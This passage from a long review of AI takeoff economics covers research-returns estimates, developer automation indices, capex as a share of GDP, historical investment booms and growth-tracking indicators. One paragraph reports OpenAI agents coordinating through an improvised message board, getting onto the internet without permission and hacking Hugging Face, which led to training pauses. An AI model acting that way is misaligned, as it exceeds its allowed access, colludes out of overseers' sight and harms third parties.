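The second version gave an elasticity of −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu then repeated both versions with different samples and methods:

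| Sample or method | σ, compute and labour | σ, frontier-size experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column the estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of 1, the dividing line in their theory. If the value is above 1, an explosion needs only r greater than 1. If it is exactly 1, the λ for labour alone must exceed β, which is harder. If it is below 1, limited compute eventually stops the acceleration unless ideas get *easier* to find as research proceeds. They consider that fairly implausible, since human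 researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

The possible gain also depends on how far the elasticity is below 1. If thinking and experiments again have equal weight, unlimited thinking does not raise research output at an elasticity of zero, but can raise it up to fourfold at 0.67 and roughly 300-fold at 0.89. In the last case, it would be a long time before experiments became much of a bottleneck.

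The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they set it at a third of training compute everywhere, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one.

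An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant over time. But assuming a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-size experiments never changes in the data. The second regression therefore can't detect companies substituting between experiments and people, and its near-zero result is poor evidence that they couldn't. The idea behind the regression is still reasonable. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were complete, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it did, by a large amount.

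Whether AI research can accelerate itself may depend on whether AI systems can learn more from small experiments. The ability to extrapolate from such experiments could change the condition for an explosion, but only if it improves along with the AI, so that each unit of compute allows more useful tests. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but they judge the evidence on compute bottlenecks to be mixed.

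### If compute keeps growing

Developers are in fact adding chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If C grows at a rate n and r is below 1, the growth of efficiency settles at

g = λn / (β − λ)

With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, efficiency grows at a rate of 4n, four times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. If people did the same research and their numbers grew at the rate n, efficiency would grow at only 0.8n. So a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still multiply the effect of new chips several times. The multiple rises without limit as r approaches 1 from below, which is another reason to expect a gradual change around r = 1.

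Growth in compute can also be part of the feedback, because revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but another 0.4 from the economic loops would bring the total to 1.1. Outside investment weakens the economic loops for now, because it funds much of AI companies' research and depends on expectations as well as on what AI can do.

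Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for explosive growth in networks where progress in one field of research helps others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, growth became infinite within six years of software research being fully automated, with 5 per cent of the work in other sectors also automated. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. That finding agrees with Tadepalli's second condition, although Tadepalli never assumes full automation.

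Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are rough judgements, and they are not independent of the paper with Davidson, because the piece draws on the same mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden that led to that paper. Chip production has the best odds but is also the slowest loop, since it involves building factories.

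### The strength of the loop in 2026

Most of these estimates describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the software loop already sustains itself. In their model, the answer depends on the product of three numbers: the returns ratio, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of more efficient algorithms on AI capability. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index. If the returns ratio is 1 and the last number is 6.5, the loop sustains itself when each additional point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are one point apart.

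Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but they think the gain per point has been rising.

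The fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which over the same 16 points would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Research also needs compute, so it speeds up by less than the people doing it do. But the required 15 per cent is just as uncertain, and a forecaster can find the requirement met or missed by choosing among published estimates. If algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, the returns ratio is 2.1 and the requirement drops to about 7 per cent, which the fourfold figure would meet.

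The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total compute. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Further work on that process then adds almost nothing until AI can also improve the other. Some processes also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

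Developers publish more direct measures of automation, and these have risen quickly. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's broader index measures the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

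According to Tadepalli, Anthropic built the index by dividing its work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it and rating how far AI had automated it. The company has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or see which kinds of work remain to be automated.

If the index did measure the share x in the equations above, 26 per cent would be well below the threshold for every central estimate of r. With an elasticity of 1, the loop would sustain itself at that level only if r were at least 3.8. By the formula from Davidson's model, automating 26 per cent of tasks would multiply research output by between 1.4 and 2.5. The speed of the rise is more striking than the level, but five months is a short record, and AI probably takes over the easiest work first.

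The gap between these figures and productivity is also large. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet its staff claimed only a fourfold gain in productivity, which is probably an overestimate. Writing code is only one part of research, and longer code isn't always better. Anthropic also tested how well its models choose the next step in research. In April 2026 its model Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. If that result holds up, it matters more than the increase in code, because this kind of judgement was expected to be hard to automate.

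OpenAI's results are mixed. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. It didn't say what the share had been, so the rise could have been from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. GPT-6 still fails on some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

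All these numbers come from the companies that sell the systems. Chan and colleagues, who include people from Anthropic and OpenAI, agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but think newer systems are probably getting close. Both they and Cunningham and colleagues want developers to report how they split their research spending. If companies spend sensibly, as is usually assumed, AI's share of that spending shows how much research would gain from a little more AI labour. That share would be a better guide to the strength of the loop than the share of code that AI writes.

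### Pauses and the time between generations

The equations assume that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a developer has to train a new system, test it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite by any finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. When r was 1.2, infinitely many doublings fitted into 15 years. If each generation takes at least three months, at most 60 fit into those years, and progress stays finite however large each step is.

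Progress can still be extremely fast. Ord describes a class of growth that eventually exceeds every exponential curve without reaching infinity. For instance, a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of A rises more slowly than one proportional to any positive power of A, but it never stops rising. Models that use only powers of A exclude this possibility, because in them all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity.

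Large training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can shorten the development cycle by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient training would help too, but nobody knows how much time either can save.

People can also lengthen it by pausing training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated through an improvised message board. They got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI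 Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

No takeoff model based on compute and returns would have predicted those dates. The decisions followed what the agents had done and did not require compute or automation to reach a particular level. Local politics has also affected the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that residents' opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable worldwide way to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI.

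A single pause of all research delays every later advance by the length of the pause, but it doesn't change r. If progress is accelerating, a two-week pause late in the process delays far more progress than one at the start. Requiring a month of testing before each new generation could begin work would do more, because it would limit developers to twelve generations a year however good their AI researchers became. By Ord's argument, that would rule out infinite growth at any value of r, though each generation could still be a large improvement.

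## AI investment as a share of GDP

Outsiders can't observe how strongly AI research feeds back into itself, but the largest technology companies report their capital expenditure (capex) every quarter. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses these reports to estimate how large a productivity gain the companies must expect. If the estimate is sound, capex could signal faster growth before it shows up in output.

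### What the companies spend

The series adds up the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capex ($ billions) | Share of US GDP | Share of US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% | 19.2% |

None of the five companies has published a spending forecast for 2027. Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from signed leases, customer contracts and recent growth.

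The percentages divide worldwide spending by American GDP, so a data centre in Ireland raises them without adding to American investment. If a quarter of the money were spent abroad, counting only American investment would lower the 2026 share from 2.4 per cent to 1.8. Worldwide spending is well below 1 per cent of world output.

The total also includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put AI's share at roughly 75 per cent. But the total leaves out xAI and specialised data-centre firms such as CoreWeave, which together spent about $41 billion in 2025 and may spend about $95 billion in 2026, so the two errors partly cancel out.

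Third, the series makes spending appear to double in 2026 because it omits about $70 billion that Microsoft and Oracle spent in the second half of 2025. For these two companies, it uses financial years up to 2025 and roughly the calendar year for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* gives a rise of 77 per cent for the four largest companies, from $410 billion to $725 billion.

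The companies' own plans for 2026 are close to the forecast in the table. Techzine's *Quarterly results* gives $190 billion for Microsoft, higher than the $175 billion Wachter and Wachter used. The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* gives about $200 billion for Amazon and $125–145 billion for Meta, in line with Wachter and Wachter's figures. Using $135 billion for Meta, the middle of its range, along with $180 billion for Alphabet and $65 billion for Oracle, the five-company total is about $770 billion, still 2.4 per cent of US GDP.

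Some of the growth in spending only reflects higher prices. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to more expensive memory chips. Paying more for the same chips raises AI investment's share of GDP without adding computing power.

### From spending to a productivity gain

A company buys another server only if it expects the server to pay for itself. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want a real return of 15 per cent a year on AI equipment, and that the equipment loses 25 per cent of its value each year. Each dollar of equipment therefore has to earn 40 cents a year. Each additional server earns a little less than the one before, so the company stops buying when another dollar of equipment would earn less than 40 cents. If the technology improves, all the servers earn more, and the company can buy more until that point is reached again. In the model, when the technology becomes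 m times as productive, companies want m times as much equipment.

The next step is to work out m from the spending. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If that was just enough to replace the quarter of their equipment that wore out, they owned $620 billion of it. After the improvement, they replace a year's wear on the old stock, buy the extra equipment, and then replace the wear on the larger stock for three more years. Over 2024–27 they therefore spend, in billions of dollars,

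620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75·m]

The capex figures for those four years add up to $2,452 billion, which gives an m of about 2.7.

Modest changes to the inputs change this result considerably. The estimate for 2027 makes up about 44 per cent of the $2,452 billion. If spending that year only matched 2026, m would be 2.4. The formula also assumes that companies buy all the extra equipment at the start, but most of it is bought in 2026 and 2027 and will have had little time to wear out. Adding each year's purchases and subtracting wear gives a stock of about $2,160 billion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the original. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that late spending raises the estimate.

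It is less clear what the 2.7 measures. Wachter and Wachter treat it as an improvement that had already happened before 2024, but companies also buy equipment for improvements they only hope for. In the same model, companies would want just as much equipment if there had been no improvement so far and they saw a 50 per cent chance of a 4.9-fold one next year. Cheaper finance has a similar effect. If investors accepted a 10 per cent return instead of 15, companies would want 22 per cent more equipment without any gain in productivity. (Wachter and Wachter think required returns have risen, if anything, which would make the true gain larger.)

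### Five, 20 or 58 points of growth

Before the boom, the AI sector produced about 3.1 per cent of American output. If it becomes 2.7 times as large and everything else stays the same, GDP rises by 1.7 times 3.1 per cent, or about 5 per cent. Spread over 2024 to 2030, that adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth, which is valuable but far from an economic takeoff.

The investment data imply only this, even if the companies are right. The larger numbers come from assuming a 50 per cent chance of another improvement, as big as the first, in 2029 and again in 2030. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 per cent because it expresses the most uncertainty about a yes-or-no event.

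| Further improvements | Probability | AI productivity multiplied by | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7 | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 7.2 | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 19.5 | 58% | 39% |

(The paper's introduction gives about 40 per cent for the last case, but its results give 58.)

The extra growth averages about 26 points when weighted by these probabilities. If each improvement had a 10 per cent chance instead, the average would drop to about 8.5 points, even though every spending figure would stay the same. The data also don't justify assuming that later improvements would be as large as the first, or that there would be two chances instead of one or five.

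After 2030, the model uses a 4 per cent annual chance of another improvement, a figure derived from share prices. S&P 500 companies pay dividends worth 1.06 per cent of their share price. If investors require an annual return of about 8 per cent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 per cent a year, and a 4 per cent chance of a 2.7-fold gain produces roughly that growth. But this calculation attributes the growth expected from the whole market to the AI sector. It also ignores share buybacks, through which American companies return a great deal of cash to shareholders. Counting buybacks would lower the implied growth rate.

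In the model, investment rises in proportion to expected productivity whether it starts from 0.6 or 3.4 per cent of GDP, so there is no critical share. This is closer to Rostow's later view, that high investment results from growth, than to his ten per cent rule.

### Railways, electricity and telecommunications

Earlier investment booms can show whether spending on this scale usually comes before faster growth.

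Spending on British railway construction peaked in 1847 at about 7 per cent of national income, nearly three times the share forecast for AI investment in 2026. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. The railways were useful for generations, but economic growth showed no lasting increase after the boom and slowed slightly after 1870.

American railways were built in waves, several of which ended in financial panics. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 in 1916. After the panic of 1893, the owners of about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Output per person grew by about 1.7 per cent a year between 1850 and 1910. Wachter and Wachter consider the railway expansion the closest parallel to AI. They point out that railways abandoned 63 per cent of the peak mileage, but only decades later, when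 cars and motorways had taken their traffic.

Electricity took about 40 years to spread from power companies to factories and services. The first public power stations opened in the 1880s, but American manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, after many factory owners had rearranged their buildings around electric motors. A forecaster who tracked only investment in power stations would have missed the spending by factories, which mattered just as much. Investors in electricity companies often did well for decades, but the collapse of Samuel Insull's utility group in 1932 wiped out many of them.

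Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent of American GDP in the late 1990s. Productivity grew faster from about 1995 to the mid-2000s, then slowed. Wachter and Wachter say this "IT boom" multiplied output per person by 1.5 in ten years, which would mean growth of 4.1 per cent a year. Actual growth after inflation was little more than half that, so their figure probably includes inflation. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, and the telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt.

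British railways and telecommunications were both false alarms if the term means a boom that was not followed by a lasting shift to much faster growth. American railways are a borderline case, because growth sped up only gradually over many decades. Electricity counts as a hit only for a forecaster willing to wait 40 years. Telecommunications would also count as a hit if a decade of faster growth were enough. All four technologies proved important, but investors suffered large losses in every case. The size of the boom did not reliably indicate how much growth would increase. Britain's railway boom was the largest, yet no visible acceleration followed, while the much smaller telecommunications boom coincided with a decade of faster growth.

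AI equipment also wears out much faster than railways or fibre-optic cables, which new owners could buy cheaply after a crash and use for decades. At a depreciation rate of 25 per cent a year, AI equipment loses about two-thirds of its value in four years. Replacing the equipment that wears out in a stock worth $2,160 billion costs about $540 billion a year, or 1.7 per cent of US GDP. AI investment could therefore exceed the telecommunications peak by 2028 without the stock of computing equipment growing.

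### Why companies might spend too much

Wachter and Wachter say that their method reveals what managers believe, and that managers can all be wrong together, as they were about fibre-optic cables. The five companies also depend on some of the same customers. Amazon's plans for 2027 rely partly on large orders from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI is the largest source of demand for Microsoft's AI computing. If one of these customers couldn't pay, more than one company's forecast could be wrong.

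Demand has been real so far, with cloud computing revenue rising by 63 per cent at Google and 28 per cent at Amazon in the first quarter of 2026. But the spending has used up most of Amazon's spare cash. Over the preceding twelve months, its free cash flow (what remains after running costs and capex) fell by 95 per cent to $1.2 billion, The Next Web reports. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, the large companies are borrowing more to cover the shortfall, although their finances remain strong.

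Fast-growing sales also don't show that the equipment will earn enough. Microsoft's AI business had annualized sales of $37 billion in early 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. In the model, each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year after wages and other running costs, which comes to about $670 billion a year on $1,670 billion of equipment. Some of that will come from ordinary cloud computing.

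Rivalry can push spending too high even when managers judge the technology correctly. Suppose five companies compete for a market that they correctly value at $1 trillion to the winner. If each thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, their estimated chances add up to 200 per cent. Each would be willing to invest up to $400 billion, so together they could spend $2 trillion to win $1 trillion.

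Wachter and Wachter respond by calculating the gain separately for each company, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The results run from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the implied gain is large for all five. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that hopes to take its rivals' customers will expand even if the technology hasn't improved. Oracle, which started with the least equipment, has the most to gain that way. Companies with market power might also hold back investment to keep prices high, in which case the true gain would be larger than the gain inferred from spending. Spending figures alone aren't enough to tell these motives apart.

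Building data centres also raises GDP, whether or not anyone uses them. National accounts count construction and equipment as output when companies invest in them, and subtract any imports. AI investment contributed roughly 0.4 percentage points of the 2.2 per cent growth in American GDP in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or about a fifth.

The contribution of AI investment to GDP growth depends on how fast the investment rises. Leaving imports aside, a rise from 1.2 to 2.4 per cent of GDP in one year adds about 1.2 points to that year's growth. If investment then stays at 2.4 per cent, it adds almost nothing the next year. A forecaster could easily mistake faster GDP growth during the construction boom for the start of a takeoff, then see growth slow while AI is still improving.

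### Models with a critical rate of investment

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, did find a critical level of investment, but above it their model produces repeated booms and busts instead of a takeoff. It follows the supply of a product (x), the demand for it (y) and investment in it (z):

- Supply rises with investment and wears away at a steady rate: dx/dt = b·z − d·x
- Demand recovers towards the size of the market, u, and falls as people buy: dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/u) − α·x·y
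- Investment rises with sales and otherwise fades: dz/dt = α·x·y − c·z

Here r is the speed at which demand recovers, and b, c and d are also constants. The critical quantity is α, which sets how strongly investment responds to sales. With the paper's values, the product disappears from the market if α is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, supply and demand stabilize. Above about 0.005, investment responds so strongly that supply overshoots demand. Sales and then investment collapse, and the cycle repeats once demand recovers.

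These cut-offs can't be compared with the 2.4 per cent of GDP in the capex figures, because α is a rate of response and isn't measured relative to the size of the economy. Roman and Bertolotti chose the values to illustrate the types of behaviour and did not fit them to the AI industry. α also sets how quickly purchases satisfy demand, so it doesn't measure investment alone.

The cut-offs also vary in inverse proportion to the size of the market, so a market twice as large becomes unstable at half the value of α. In a larger version of the model, ten related technologies enlarge one another's markets. With an α of 0.001, this version reaches a steady state when progress spreads slowly between technologies, but goes through chaotic booms and busts when it spreads five times as fast. Each boom is generally larger than the last, until demand collapses to zero. Knowing the investment parameter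 alone is therefore not enough to predict which outcome will occur.

*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, a Research Square preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives a threshold for the share of research effort that AI contributes, not for the share of GDP invested in AI. With the preprint's baseline numbers, growth becomes explosive when AI's share of research effort passes about 93 per cent. This threshold is similar to the automation threshold of 1/r for research tasks, but it has an additional term because AI researchers become more efficient as compute accumulates.

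AI investment is only an assumption in the model, starting at 2 per cent of GDP. The calibration in *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* adds a second threshold, a critical stock of AI capital that the economy reaches after about 46 years. But the size of that stock was chosen partly to produce that date, so the date isn't an independent prediction.

Two of the preprint's proofs also have flaws. One is meant to show that the research threshold rises when people and AI are poor substitutes for each other, but its formula raises a number below 1 to a power above 1, which lowers the threshold. Another includes the remark "Wait, this suggests the premium falls", which contradicts the result being proved. The basic idea of a critical research share doesn't depend on these steps, but the preprint's numbers and dates deserve little weight.

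A critical investment rate makes more sense when machines can replace workers completely. Sriket, in *Automation and Growth in the Solow Model*, adds automation to Solow's model as a separate kind of capital and finds that the saving rate and other parameters help determine the economy's long-run path. In Solow's original model, diminishing returns stop high saving from sustaining growth, but they may disappear if machines can do the workers' jobs.

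Suppose that each dollar of capital then adds 25 cents of output a year, however much capital exists, and that wear and population growth together reduce capital per person by 5 per cent a year. Capital per person then grows at an annual rate of 0.25·s − 0.05, where s is the share of output that people save and invest. It shrinks if the saving rate is below 20 per cent and grows without end if the rate is above 20 per cent. This threshold is similar to the one in Rostow's rule, but it follows from a mechanism.

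The critical saving rate still wouldn't help a forecaster much with AI capex, because it applies to saving in the whole economy and depends on how much the machines produce. If each dollar of capital added 50 cents of output instead of 25, a saving rate of 10 per cent would be enough. Most rich countries already invest more than that, so the takeoff would depend on whether the machines could replace workers, and a forecaster couldn't have predicted it from the investment share.

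## From AI capability to economic growth

The economist William Nordhaus also thought that a takeoff would depend on how well machines can replace workers. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he proposed six tests of whether a takeoff was coming, all using ordinary economic statistics. He defined a singularity as the point when advances in computing push economic growth above 20 per cent a year.

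### Six tests for a singularity

His model has two inputs: labour, which grows slowly if at all, and "information capital" such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and growth in output per person eventually fades. If it is above 1, firms keep shifting towards information capital, whose share of income approaches 100 per cent. The economy can produce more of this capital, so growth accelerates without limit. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

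Each test looks for something that should happen on the way there:

| Test | Reasoning | American data up to about 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Machines can then take over from workers | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | This is the main effect of a singularity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
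| Rising capital share of income | Machines earn what workers used to earn | Up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Information capital builds up quickly | Capital fell slowly relative to output | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Firms buy more of the input that improves fastest | Rising, mainly because of intellectual property | Positive |
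| Productivity gains hidden by poor measurement | Industries that use computers would show unexplained gains | No broad gains | Negative |

Nordhaus then used the two positive tests to estimate how far off a singularity was. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital earns about 80 per cent of income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and reached the same conclusion in the final version of the paper, published in 2021.

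These dates come from extending past trends in a straight line, although growth accelerates in the model. If a new kind of AI made it much easier to replace workers, the trends would change, and no data from before 2015 could show when. The tests are therefore good evidence that a singularity had not begun by 2015, but weak evidence about the rest of the century.

### The Takeoff Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, also called the Takeoff Tracker, applies this approach in a monthly scoreboard of 12 indicators. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

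The Lab drops the elasticity test because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It leaves out hidden productivity gains because they are, by definition, missing from the standard accounts. It drops the ratio of capital to output because it can't tell which way the ratio should move. Firms might install a lot of equipment before it produces much, which would raise the ratio, but each machine would eventually produce more and more, which would lower it.

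Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise, but part of his disagreement with the Lab is about how to measure capital. He adjusts capital for quality, so a chip that is twice as good counts as twice as much capital. Without that adjustment, his equations imply that output outgrows capital near a singularity, as the Lab expects.

The Lab added several indicators, including interest rates, energy use and the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. If that share reached 100 per cent for electronics, machines could make more machines without human labour.

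To decide whether a reading is unusual, the Lab fits a straight trend to each series, typically from 1997 to 2019, and measures how long departures from the trend tend to last. It uses these results to generate many artificial histories and fits a new trend to each one to allow for errors in the original trend. It then simulates the years after 2019 with the trend held flat at its 2010 value. The Lab compares the actual data with the normal range from these simulations, using one-year averages for both. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of takeoff, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory.

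In June 2026 the ratings were:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity; labour productivity; real interest rates; capital's share in the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |
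| Contradictory | None |

The Lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Output and productivity, which a takeoff would have to raise, showed no break from the past.

Both strong ratings went to series that, in the Lab's words, continue their "historical upward trend". Because the simulations hold the trend at its 2010 level, a series can earn a strong rating by continuing to rise at its usual rate. For example, a share that has risen by 0.3 points every year since before 2010 would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026. If ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2 points, that would put it at about the 99th percentile, even though its rate of increase hasn't changed. The Lab chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as evidence too. But capital's share was already rising in Nordhaus's data, long before AI could have caused it, so its rating is weak evidence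 about AI.

### False alarms and late alarms

A dozen indicators will sometimes raise an alarm by chance. If nothing has changed, each has a 5 per cent chance of a strong rating, so the chance that at least one of 12 independent indicators gets one is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 per cent

At least one rating of mild or better would occur by chance 93 per cent of the time, so a single such rating means very little. Two or more strong ratings would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Five or more ratings of mild or better, as in June, would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

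Those last two figures make the June reading look more unusual than it was. The indicators aren't independent. Two measure energy and several measure software or capital income, and related series tend to raise alarms together. Rising trends add further alarms. The Lab also checks every month, which makes a false alarm at some point over several years even more likely.

Nobody can calculate how often the tracker would detect a real AI takeoff, because the data contain none to test it on.

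Most of the indicators would also confirm a takeoff rather than predict it. The Lab says it prefers direct measures of economic impact to leading indicators, which are more speculative. Averaging over a year adds to the delay. If growth jumped overnight from 2 to 6 per cent, the one-year average would take nine months to reach 5 per cent.

Real interest rates are the main exception, because they depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. The tracker's neutral rating for interest rates suggests that investors in government bonds did not expect explosive growth, though they could be wrong. Equipment and electricity use may also rise early, because companies build data centres before they use them, but both would rise just as much in an investment boom that ended in a crash.

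Poor measurement could delay the warning further. According to research summarised in the newsletter Import AI, American spending on computing for AI rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, while computing capacity grew by more than 200 per cent a year. In earlier cases of mismeasurement, according to the same research, the fast-improving technology mostly complemented workers, whereas AI may replace them. Still, if AI were already making other industries much more productive, some of the gain should appear in their output, and the tracker found no break in that output.

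### When half of all tasks become nearly free

AI could also become far more capable without raising GDP by nearly as much. Economists call the tasks that machines can't do "weak links" because they limit total output when tasks are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution below 1).

Suppose an economy spends half its money on tasks that AI can do and half on tasks that only people can do. AI cuts the cost of the first half to a fraction c of what it was, and workers move freely to the second half. With an elasticity of 0.5, the cost of producing one unit of output falls to

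(½·√c + ½)²

of its old level. Output from the same resources rises in inverse proportion:

| Cost of the automated half | Its share of spending | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 24% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| One hundredth | 9% | 3.3 | 10 |
| One ten-thousandth | 1% | 3.9 | 100 |

(The spending shares are for an elasticity of 0.5.)

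Even if AI did half of all tasks for free, output could rise at most fourfold. Most of that gain would come from the first hundredfold fall in the cost of those tasks. A second hundredfold fall would be a major technical achievement, but it would raise output by less than a fifth.

The second column shows why. As the automated work gets cheaper, people spend more of their money on whatever is still scarce. At the start, a 10 per cent fall in the cost of automated work raises output by about 5 per cent. Once that work accounts for 9 per cent of spending, the same fall raises output by less than 1 per cent. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* makes a related argument that GDP has no necessary connection with technological capacity, because each good counts according to its share of spending.

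American households have behaved somewhat like this. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. The effect slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. But in the information-technology categories, prices fell while the share of spending rose.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, shows that this effect can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly all the work. It can also prevent explosive growth when AI automates research. But the ceiling disappears if the elasticity between tasks is 1 or higher, as the last column shows, and some estimates are below 1 while others are above it.

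The table gives the size of the gain but not its speed, which depends on how fast people adopt the technology. If output quadruples over 10 years, it grows by 15 per cent a year. If the same technology takes 20 years to quadruple output, growth is 7 per cent a year, and if it takes 40 years, about as long as electricity took to spread through American industry, growth is 3.5 per cent. After the transition, growth again depends on improvements in the work that people still do.

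### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of this transition built for the Anthropic Institute. The model divides workers into cognitive workers, such as managers and office staff, and everyone else. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive workers' tasks. The elasticity between tasks is 0.5, as in the example above.

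To a first approximation, AI raises productivity by

labour's share of income × m × d × a

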